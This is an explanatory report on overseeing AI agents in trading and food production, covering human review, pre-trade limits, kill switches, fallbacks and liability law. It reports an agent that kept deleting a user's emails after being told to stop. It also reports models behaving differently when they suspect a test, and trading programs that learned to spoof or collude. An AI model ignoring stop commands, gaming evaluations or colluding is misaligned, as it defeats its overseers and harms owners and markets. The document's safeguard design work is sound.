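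Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its requests. This proves little on its own, because most of the requests may have been fine. New users approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, so many had probably switched from approving requests to watching the agent.

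### Adjusting sales forecasts

Sales forecasting provides much more evidence from real businesses, because planners have corrected software forecasts for decades. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies in Britain, including a food manufacturer and a national retailer. Planners changed 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at the food manufacturer.

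At the three companies other than the retailer, the planners' changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes helped most, probably because planners needed a good reason to risk one. Small changes made little difference and sometimes increased the error.

Planners were also too optimistic. More than a third of their upward changes went in the wrong direction. For example, if a planner raises the software's forecast from 600 sales to 650 and customers buy 580, the error grows from 20 to 70. If planners had made only their downward changes, they would have reduced the average error by more than 20 points.

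When the retailer's planners raised forecasts, the average error increased from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage rather than how much customers would probably buy. If ordering software treats such an estimate as a sales forecast and adds its own safety stock, the shop will order too much.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, and there was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. In the experiments in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters knew how much promotions usually raised sales, but other details distracted them from that average.

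Automating corrections to forecasts doesn't necessarily prevent errors. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes a system that adjusts forecasts using experience from similar periods. The system's failures included adjusting forecasts in the wrong direction and changing ones that were already accurate.

### Overriding automated orders

Two field experiments measured how overrides affect profit and found opposite results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose software recommended removing certain products from stores. In the experiment, which covered 4,397 products, some stores followed the software, while in others merchants could overrule it. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing, for which past sales are a poor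 guide, but reduced profits on mature and declining products.

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the sales forecasts that went into an ordering algorithm. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The experiment involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products, according to the paper's web appendix. About 97% of the gain came from the top fifth of products by the previous year's earnings, and changing forecasts for some low-earning products reduced profits. Among established products, merchants changed about 80% of forecasts for both high and low earners. They could probably have kept most of the benefit with far less work by changing forecasts only for high-earning products.

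The experiments differ in too many ways to say for certain why their results conflict. One plausible reason is that merchants in the later experiment changed only the forecast and let the software calculate the order. They could use what they knew about demand without having to work out stock levels.

The web appendix also explains how a well-informed person can make a forecast worse. If *ε* is the software's error and *η* is the merchant's change, the variance of the new error is

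var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The second term is the variation that the merchant's changes add. The third is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Changes that are only slightly better than random will therefore add more error than they remove. In this experiment, the changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

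Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested people alongside a language model in a classroom experiment for *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. The 69 participants played an ordering game with up to three products, using a different arrangement for each. A conventional ordering formula gave advice in every arrangement.

| Who places the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
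| A language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| The language model, with optional human guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People did best when they read the model's reasoning and made every final decision. Giving the model occasional guidance worked no better than leaving it alone. People noticed when deliveries were lost, while the formula, and sometimes the model, kept counting them as incoming stock. They also adjusted orders for a blazer to suit the season.

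These players considered one product at a time, whereas a shop may have thousands. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

### Too much trust and too little

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested investment advice at a German savings bank. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten personal loans, saw an AI system's risk ratings, and then gave their final recommendations. The final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI system's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

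The researchers then gave advice to 137 customers, who followed it more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans. A further experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made the advice more emotionally appealing rather than making it seem more accurate. Customers benefited because most of the recommendations were right, but a banker's involvement could also make bad advice more persuasive.

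People often follow AI advice only partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products. Each then saw a randomly assigned aggressive or cautious AI recommendation, and 81% revised their choices. Most of those who did moved towards the advice, by about half of the suggested change on average. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not detectably improve their return for that risk, and adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. Moving halfway is a poor substitute for checking the advice, because it follows good and bad recommendations to the same extent.

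Distrust can do just as much harm. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that people are less tolerant of errors from algorithms than from other people, so they may reject software that is more accurate than they are. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) reports that planners sometimes change a forecast because the previous one had a large error. But a large error doesn't always mean something is wrong, since sales should fall outside a reliable 80% forecast range one time in five.

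### When human judgement helps

Human judgement is most useful when a person has information the software lacks. A merchant may know, for example, that a supplier is about to launch a promotion. A person can also check a model's sources. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) found that stock recommendations from four language-model products contained errors, including outdated or invented information. The models could beat the market with proper guidance and supervision, and basing the recommendations on official company filings made them more accurate.

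People can also recognise rare or absurd situations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for £0.01. Almost anyone would have caught these mistakes, although a simple price limit would have too. In the Dutch greenhouse contest, staff saved a crop after the irrigation algorithm stopped watering it.

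When goals conflict, someone has to decide which matters more. Software can estimate how much yield a farm would lose by using less fertiliser, but the farmer has to decide whether cleaner water is worth that loss. There is little evidence that human changes to AI advice improve such decisions. In the Nebraska cornfield trial, for instance, researchers adjusted some of ChatGPT's advice, but the results don't show how much their changes helped.

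Human judgement is least useful for small corrections to routine forecasts, and it can be harmful when the person badly wants a particular answer. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared seven language models with 1,201 people on 12 investment opportunities, and the models detected fraud better. Investors who believe in a fraudulent scheme tend to explain away the warning signs, so their approval is a weak safeguard.

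### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors need enough time to check important decisions, and a company can give them that time by reducing false alerts and showing them the most expensive or least reversible decisions first. The ordering experiments suggest letting the software handle orders for most low-earning products.

The supervisor also needs to understand what each action will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. A prompt that reads "Sell half of your savings at the current price, which may not be available again" is more likely to make someone stop and think than one that reads "Sell 200 shares."

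Supervisors need the authority to say no and a stop command that works. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails and continued after she told it to stop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends that supervisors not benefit from approving the output. For example, a manager who earns a bonus on trading volume has a reason to approve doubtful trades.

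Finally, supervisors need practice. If software makes 990 of the 1,000 decisions a buyer used to make each year, the buyer makes only ten, and those may be the hardest. There is little direct evidence of skill loss in finance or farming, but there is some in medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before the clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

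*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular exercises without AI and rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. A company could also mix known bad decisions into the alerts, much as food factories test contaminant detectors with pieces of metal. If a reviewer approves 8 of 20 planted errors, the company knows it needs safeguards besides human review.

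## Limits, stops and fallbacks outside the AI system

Some failures happen too fast for human supervisors to stop. On 1 August 2012, a fault at the US brokerage Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, while staff were still looking for the cause. Knight's software followed fixed rules and didn't use AI, but an AI trading agent also needs the safeguards that Knight lacked.

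### Knight Capital, 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight updated the program so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange service starting on 1 August. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the program's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

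The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had counted the shares traded for each order and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not retest the code. The new release reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. When orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, the old code kept sending trades for them even after the orders were complete.

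Knight traded more than 397 million shares in response to 212 small customer orders, or about 1.9 million shares per order. It was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the program and the old code, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring tool did not display the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block orders.

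Knight also had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. For any automated system,

loss = loss rate × time to detect and stop the fault.

A firm losing money at Knight's rate would lose $1 million in six seconds, so only an automatic stop could keep the loss below that. At the average trading pace that morning, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about one second. If software had then blocked further orders, and Knight had lost the same 7% of the position's value, the fault would have cost about $140,000.

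*Recommendations for Risk Controls for Trading Firms* (2010), from FIA, the futures industry's trade body, had already advised firms to enforce such limits automatically.

### Limits on a trading agent

The simplest protection is to restrict the money an agent can reach. A separate account holding $2,000 normally caps the owner's loss at $2,000, whatever the model does. The cap fails if the account refills automatically from the owner's savings, or if the agent can borrow money or sell shares it doesn't own. For example, if the agent sells $2,000 of borrowed shares and the price triples, buying them back costs $6,000 and the owner loses $4,000.

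Pre-trade checks are simple programs that inspect each order before it can be executed. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) includes a maximum order size, a maximum position during the day and a price tolerance, which rejects orders too far from the market price. FIA notes elsewhere that traders, brokers and exchanges can all run such checks. A mistake by one of them therefore may not remove the protection.

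A size check misses a fault made up of many small orders, like Knight's. Knight checked prices, but it allowed any order within 9.5% of the market price and exempted orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 orders had. The SEC found that Knight needed a control such as comparing the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. The equivalent for an agent approved to buy 20 shares is a program that blocks any purchase beyond 20.

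Pre-trade checks can also block a good order. In a rapidly falling market, a price tolerance based on an old quote may reject a sale that would have limited the loss.

Position limits have to count orders that the broker has not yet filled. Suppose an agent may hold up to $2,000 of one share and already has $1,500. It sends three orders of $400 in quick succession. A check that counts only current holdings approves each order, because $1,500 plus $400 is within the limit, and the agent has $2,700 once all three are filled. Knight's position limits also left out unfilled orders.

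Another gap appears when an agent trades through several systems. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2019) calls brokers' limits on such clients "speed bumps" because a broker may not be able to check every order against the client's full position. Hygentra, which sells trading agents, limited each agent to five open positions but began running a second copy of each in May 2026. Naja and colleagues checked the limit separately for each copy. The second copies opened 31% of their positions while the first copy already had the same bet on the same asset, so an owner using both could have had twice the intended exposure.

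A loss limit applies over a chosen period, and losses that stay within a short-period limit can add up to a large total. An agent that loses 2% a day for 30 days loses 45% of the account (1 − 0.98³⁰) without ever exceeding a 2% daily limit, so it also needs a limit on the total loss. Neither limit can guarantee a maximum loss, because prices sometimes jump. If a share closes at $50 and opens the next day at $40, a rule that acts at $48.50 takes effect only after a 20% loss. FARSIGHT's simulations showed that forced selling at the limit can make matters worse for everyone.

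### Kill switches and circuit breakers

A kill switch stops an agent at once, without waiting for the model's decision. It should block new orders at the broker, because a crashed program can't respond to a stop command. It usually cancels unfilled orders too, though cancelling all of them could remove a stop-loss order that protects the account.

An agent's existing positions remain after a kill switch stops it, and stopping halfway through a plan can leave them exposed. Suppose an agent buys $50,000 of shares and is about to bet $50,000 on a fall in the whole market as protection. If the kill switch activates between the two orders and both the shares and the market fall 4%, the owner loses $2,000 that the second trade would have covered. An interview in the trade magazine Global Trading describes a useful compromise, in which a client near a limit can still reduce a position but can't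 enlarge it.

Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading across the whole market. Under US rules dating from 2013, share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close. A second pause follows at 13%, and trading ends for the day at 20%. The pauses give investors time to check the news, but they don't protect someone whose AI agent is losing money in a calm market.

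During a trading pause, investors cannot sell or adjust their hedges, and the fear of being trapped can lead them to sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The two thresholds were so close that investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. On 7 January, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

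The Bank of England is exploring similar controls for AI. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said the Bank's simulations with other central banks could examine guardrails that limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

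A switch that stops all AI trading across a market would need a reliable way to identify orders from AI systems. It could also remove many buyers during a sell-off, as happened in 2010 when automated market makers paused their trading. Stopping only the agents that share a faulty model would do less damage, but brokers would have to know which model each agent uses.

### Limits on food production

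A greenhouse's climate computer can limit the setpoints that a model chooses. If it limits heating setpoints to between 16 and 22 °C, a model that requests 40 °C gets 22 °C. This doesn't prevent mistakes within the range, such as keeping the air cool and damp for two weeks, which helps a fungus spread. Growers sometimes have a good reason to go outside the range, so they need a way to change it that the model can't use.

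A separate thermostat can protect the crop if the climate computer fails, provided it has its own sensor and wiring. Using the middle reading from three thermometers also protects against one of them breaking. If they read 19, 19.5 and 4 °C, the middle reading is 19 °C, whereas the average is 14.2 °C, which could switch on the heating in a warm greenhouse. No thermostat can heat a greenhouse when the boiler has run out of fuel, so there should also be an alarm that can reach someone without the site's power or internet.

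Machine interlocks prevent dangerous combinations of actions. For example, an interlock can let a fertiliser pump run only while water is flowing, which keeps concentrated fertiliser from building up in the pipes. Another can stop a food slicer when someone opens its cover, even if the software has sent a command to keep running. Interlocks cover only the hazards their designers thought of, and a faulty sensor can stop a machine when there is no danger. If that happens often, workers may disable the interlock to get their work done.

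Most of these limits restrict what a system does, but crops and animals can also die because it fails to act. A ten-minute cap on each watering prevents a flood, but it would not have helped in the Dutch greenhouse contest, where one team's algorithm stopped watering altogether. A timer that waters the plants after 24 hours without irrigation would protect against that failure, although it might occasionally water plants that were already wet enough.

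Growers also need a manual mode, with a switch on the equipment that disconnects the AI system and works without the internet. A manual mode takes staff time and requires someone nearby who knows how to run the equipment.

Shops can cap automated orders. If a faulty forecast led a shop that sells 100 units a day to order 2,000 at $2 each, it could be left with $3,800 of unsold goods. A cap of 200 units would reduce this to $200. But the cap would also block a correct order for 300 units during a rush like the one in early 2020, so sending orders above the cap to a person is better than rejecting them automatically.

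A cap doesn't prevent orders that are too small, so the shop can also set a minimum stock level that the software can't lower. This reserve helps cover missed deliveries too, but it adds storage costs and some waste.

### When switching off is dangerous

A driverless tractor is usually safest standing still, but a greenhouse in winter needs constant heat. Once the heating stops, the temperature after *t* hours is roughly

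T = T_out + (T₀ − T_out)e^(−t/τ),

where *T*₀ is the starting temperature, *T*_out is the temperature outside and *τ* describes how slowly the building loses heat. Suppose it is 18 °C inside and −10 °C outside, and *τ* is two hours. The greenhouse cools to 5 °C in about 75 minutes and reaches freezing in just over two hours.

A stop command should disconnect the AI system and leave the heating running on a simple schedule the grower has chosen. Keeping the last setpoint is less safe, because a setting that suits a sunny afternoon may be wrong at midnight.

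Dairy cows still need milking when a milking robot stops, and a long delay is painful and can lead to udder infections. If milking by hand takes ten minutes per cow, one person needs 20 hours to milk 120 cows once. A farm of that size needs a more practical fallback, such as a portable milking machine or an agreement with a neighbour.

Chickens or pigs in closed barns can die from heat within an hour or so if the fans stop on a hot day. The fans therefore need a generator and a thermostat that works without the AI system. Some barns also have side curtains that drop open when the power fails.

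### How a system earns more freedom

Owners can widen an AI system's limits gradually as the evidence improves. Tests on historical data come first because they are cheap and can reveal coding errors without risking money or crops.

Next, the system can run in shadow mode, where it receives live data and records what it would do while people make the real decisions. This shows how often it would have broken a limit or misread a sensor, but not what its decisions would have led to. For example, if the software would have opened the roof at noon but the grower kept it closed, the temperature at one o'clock reflects the grower's choice.

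The third stage uses small stakes, such as a $500 account or one greenhouse compartment. Hygentra's agents began placing real orders on 21 July 2026, after more than five months of simulated trades.

A gradual release helps only if the early stages test the part that could fail. Knight had installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the orders that triggered the fault first arrived on 1 August, when the whole system began handling them at once.

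The amount of evidence an owner needs depends on how much harm a mistake could do. After 300 decisions without a serious error, the true error rate could still be 1%. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that orders lettuce but not for one that controls barn ventilation. The decisions also need to cover a range of conditions. Hygentra's agents traded for 208 days, but volatility was high on only 34 of those days. Naja and colleagues warn that an agent is untested in conditions it has not faced, which is different from having passed.

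The owner should then relax one limit at a time and decide in advance what would lead them to restore it. Losses alone are an unreliable sign of a fault. An investment with a volatility of 16% a year and an average return near zero will lose more than 5% in about one month in seven through ordinary price movements. A duplicate order or an attempt to exceed a limit is much clearer evidence of a fault.

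After an incident, the owner should check whether other systems have the same weakness. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data in real trading. Knight corrected that system but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

A system given a new model should return to shadow mode, and its safeguards need testing after any change. In August 2026, about three weeks after real trading began, a configuration setting disabled Hygentra's stop-losses during a move to new infrastructure. A tiny trade designed to reach its stop-loss could have revealed the fault immediately.

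### When a model suspects a test

Passing a test is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, points out that safety benchmarks depend on models behaving the same way in tests and in real use.

Some of the most capable models seem to take into account that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that test awareness appeared to influence a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found that properties that make models easier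 to monitor are weakening.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but never when it suspects it is being tested, which it does in 90% of tests. The chance of seeing no violations in 100 tests is then 82% (0.998¹⁰⁰). If the agent never suspected a test, the chance would be 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰).

Live data and small real stakes make it harder for a model to distinguish a trial from ordinary work. A hard limit, such as code that rejects orders above $200, works whether or not the model detects a trial.

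### A specification for a trading agent

Suppose someone with $40,000 in savings wants an agent to trade without asking for approval. The broker, or a separate program that the agent can't change, could enforce these limits:

| Safeguard | Setting |
|---|---|
| Trial period | Three months in shadow mode, then two months with $500 |
| Account | $2,000 in cash, with no borrowing, short selling, options or automatic top-ups |
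| Permitted purchases | 50 large US companies and three index funds |
| Each order | At most $200, within 1% of a quote less than ten seconds old |
| Number of orders | At most five a day |
| Position | At most $400 in one company, including unfilled orders |
| Loss | No new purchases after losing $60 in a day or $200 from the account's highest value, but no forced sales |
| Kill switch | The broker blocks the agent's orders and cancels unfilled purchases |
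| Fallback | The owner gets an alert and decides what to do with the shares |
| Withdrawal | The owner approves every trade after a duplicate order, an attempt to exceed a limit or a change of model |

The order limits slow losses enough for a person to step in. If the agent malfunctions just after the owner's daily check, it can buy at most $1,000 of unwanted shares before the next check. If those shares fall 5%, the loss is $50. The owner can sell them directly through the broker without using up the agent's five orders.

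A sudden market fall could still cause a loss larger than the table's $200 limit. If the account is fully invested and its shares fall 20% overnight, it loses $400. The agent cannot access the remaining $38,000 of savings.

### A specification for a heated greenhouse

The right settings depend on the crop and the building. For a small cucumber greenhouse, they might be:

| Safeguard | Setting |
|---|---|
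| Trial period | One crop in shadow mode, then one crop in a single compartment |
| Heating | Setpoints from 16 to 22 °C, changing by at most 1 °C every 15 minutes |
| Watering | At most 12 waterings a day of five minutes each, with a timer that takes over after 24 hours without water |
| Sensors | The middle reading of three thermometers, with an alarm if any two differ by more than 2 °C |
| Cold | An alarm at 14 °C, and a separate thermostat that starts a backup heater at 12 °C |
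| Heat | A separate thermostat that turns off the heaters at 28 °C |
| Lost connection | The climate computer switches to the grower's day and night schedule after 15 minutes without instructions |
| Stop button | Disconnects the AI system and starts the same schedule |
| Power | A generator with fuel for 48 hours, tested every month |
| Alarm | A battery-powered device that phones the grower, then a neighbour if nobody answers within five minutes |
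| Withdrawal | The software only makes recommendations after an update, or after a backup has to correct one of its decisions |

On the −10 °C night in the earlier example, a boiler failure would trigger the alarm after about 18 minutes and the backup heater after 29. If the backup heater also failed, the grower would have about 56 minutes from the alarm until the greenhouse reached 5 °C. An alarm set at 8 °C would leave only 22 minutes, too little for a grower who lives half an hour away.

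## Who is responsible under financial and food law

The law requires brokers and food companies to have some of the safeguards described above, but it rarely makes anyone compensate an owner whose AI agent made a bad trade. People injured by unsafe food or a driverless tractor have much stronger claims.

### Who pays for one mistaken order

In the earlier example, an agent should put 5% of a $20,000 account into shares priced at $50, but it misplaces a decimal point and buys 200 shares instead of 20. If the price falls 10% before the customer notices, the loss is $1,000 instead of $100. Four parties could bear the extra $900.

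The customer initially bears all the responsibility. Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" when an agent places the orders. The risk disclosure in Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that agents can misinterpret instructions and says the company is not responsible for the resulting losses. The customer probably can't get a mistaken trade cancelled if it was made at a fair price, because exchanges mainly cancel mistaken trades when the price was far from the market price.

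The broker can't use its terms to escape every duty, since US securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with that law. The customer would have a good claim if the broker had filled the order twice or skipped an approval the customer had switched on, but here the broker did what the agent asked. US brokers must also act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but a broker can argue that it made no recommendation if the customer brought their own agent.

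That argument is weaker for the agents that Robinhood now offers inside its app. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered employees who tested an early version, said that the agent gave no investment advice, that its output came from an outside company's model, and that switching the agent off would not cancel orders it had already submitted. The terms for customers may differ, and a regulator could still decide that an agent's choice of a share counts as a recommendation.

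The company that made the agent may have greater legal duties to the customer. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that a developer could have to register as a broker if its tool helps place trades for others, or as an investment adviser if it sells advice. Registration would bring these duties. But LexBlog notes that nobody has settled whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. Some customers build their own agent from free software, so they have no company to sue.

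The model maker is the party least directly involved in the order. Its terms usually disclaim accuracy and cap damages at a small sum, and product-liability law mainly covers injuries and damaged property, not investment losses. So the customer will probably bear the whole $900 loss.

Any claim also depends on good records. In *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, Adoni (2026) quotes the lawyer Christiana Aristidou, who expects the first question in a dispute to be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. A log showing the instruction "5%" followed by an order for 200 shares would at least prove that the customer did not ask for 200. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that Robinhood's support team can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did.

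### What financial firms have to do

The US market-access rule, set out in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they enter the market. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the checks must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, fall outside set price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control the checks itself, so it can't leave them to a customer's agent. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

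The mistaken order would probably pass these checks because it costs $10,000, the customer has $20,000, and 200 shares is an ordinary size. The rule protects brokers and markets from dangerous orders, but it does not protect customers from poor investments.

A retail broker may also reach exchanges only through another firm. The rule then applies to that other firm, which sets a credit limit for the broker as a whole. One customer's mistake is unlikely to come close to that limit. The rule does not cover ordinary futures, such as corn contracts.

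The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 in its first case under the rule. Knight had lost far more, $460 million, so the loss probably did more than the fine to frighten other firms into checking their software.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) added a section on trends in generative AI, and Ruppert followed it in January 2026 with observations on agents. Ruppert lists risks including agents that exceed their authority and decisions with so many steps that they are hard to trace. The observations create no new duties, and they cover agents that brokerage firms use themselves, not those that customers connect.

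EU rules on algorithmic trading apply even when a person approves each order. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the rules cover any system in which software sets details such as an order's timing, price or quantity. They exclude software that only suggests an investment, if a person then makes the trade without an algorithm. An investment firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others and needs to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent.

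The firm must also retest an algorithm after any material change. ESMA's examples include retraining a model and replacing a data feed, so a firm whose model supplier releases a new version every few months could have to retest often. The briefing is not binding, although the rules it explains are. It is less clear how those rules apply to a private customer's agent, though Aristidou thinks they could cover some of these agents.

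The UK also holds individuals responsible. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators can penalise a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2023 the Bank of England's supervisory arm fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a failed computer migration, because he had not made sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. A manager who buys an AI agent from an outside company could face a similar penalty, but the regime doesn't normally cover managers at the company that made the model.

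The EU AI Act adds few duties for AI systems that trade or grow crops. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that set prices for life and health insurance or judge whether a person can repay a loan. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading, as Aristidou points out, or choosing how much to water a crop. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

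In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Makers of general-purpose AI models have had separate duties since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models have to report serious incidents.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Financial regulators have mostly held that existing rules are enough because they apply whatever technology a firm uses. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (May 2026), SEC Chairman Paul Atkins called it a mistake to think that AI needs an entirely new regime. He argued that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy, and that rules tied to today's models would become outdated.

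Many firms agree, at least in part. The *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) from FSOC, a council of US financial regulators, reports that participants wanted flexible rules based on principles. But some also asked regulators to update what they expect of human review when firms use agents.

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee called for stress tests specific to AI and clearer guidance on what senior managers have to know about the AI their firms use. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let regulators directly oversee the providers' services to financial firms.

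The Bank rejected the criticism on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, pointed to the Bank's 2023 principles for managing models, its regular surveys and its meetings with firms. She agreed that stress tests were useful, but said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its existing exercises. She confirmed that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers and was still gathering evidence.

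The committee had a strong case on suppliers because the regime had existed for over a year and banks already relied heavily on a few cloud companies, regardless of AI. EU authorities had named 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

By 30 June, Breeden had moved closer to the critics. In a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra, she said the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones might be needed, but she did not propose a specific rule. She also asked who should be liable when an agent makes a mistaken or fraudulent payment. US law, for example, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, but a charge may not count as unauthorised if the cardholder gave the agent permission to use the card.

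A week before the speech, seven members of Congress raised similar issues in 13 questions to the SEC about trading agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked when an agent's developer has to register, whether a broker's duties change if a customer brings an outside agent, whether the SEC requires safeguards such as position limits, and whether it needs new powers from Congress.

The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August. It also points out that Atkins's principle leaves unclear who deployed the tool when a broker supplies the account, another company supplies the model and the customer connects them.

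Technology-neutral rules work fairly well for duties such as testing software and supervising suppliers, because a regulator can check whether the firm did the work. They work much less well for offences that depend on intent. US law bans spoofing, placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it is filled. LexBlog notes that if an AI agent discovers this tactic by itself, it is unclear who had the intent. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks what could replace intent when no person is behind a financial crime.

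Collusion poses a similar problem, because US law against price-fixing requires an agreement, and the trading programs that learned to collude in simulations never made one. EU law on market manipulation also covers orders that are likely to give a misleading picture of supply, demand or price, so it depends less on intent and is easier to apply to an agent.

International guidance is at an early stage. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries from major economies, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI. The board can't make law, so each country will decide what to do with the result.

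### Unsafe food and failed crops

Food law places most of the responsibility on the company that sells the food. In the EU, a food business must keep unsafe food off the market and keep records of its suppliers and business customers. If it has reason to believe that food it sold is unsafe, it must withdraw the food and tell the authorities. Buying an AI system doesn't remove these duties. Most US food factories must write a hazard analysis and repeat it after a significant change. Letting a machine-learning model adjust how they cook food would probably count as one.

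Intent also matters less in food law than in financial crime. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rodents in a food warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, not that he meant any harm. An executive whose AI system let food become contaminated could face the same charge.

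If an optical sorter misses a piece of glass and the glass cuts someone, EU law allows the injured person to claim compensation from the food's manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can then try to recover the money from the company that made the sorter.

A new EU directive will strengthen product liability claims for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects in updates under their control. It also lets courts presume a defect when the technology is so complex that the injured person would struggle to prove one. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

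The new directive does much less for a commercial grower whose AI-controlled heating fails, because it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. The grower has to rely on the contract or on national law. If the failure destroys a €50,000 crop and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fee of €5,000, the grower bears the other €45,000 unless an insurer pays.

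### Rules for driverless tractors

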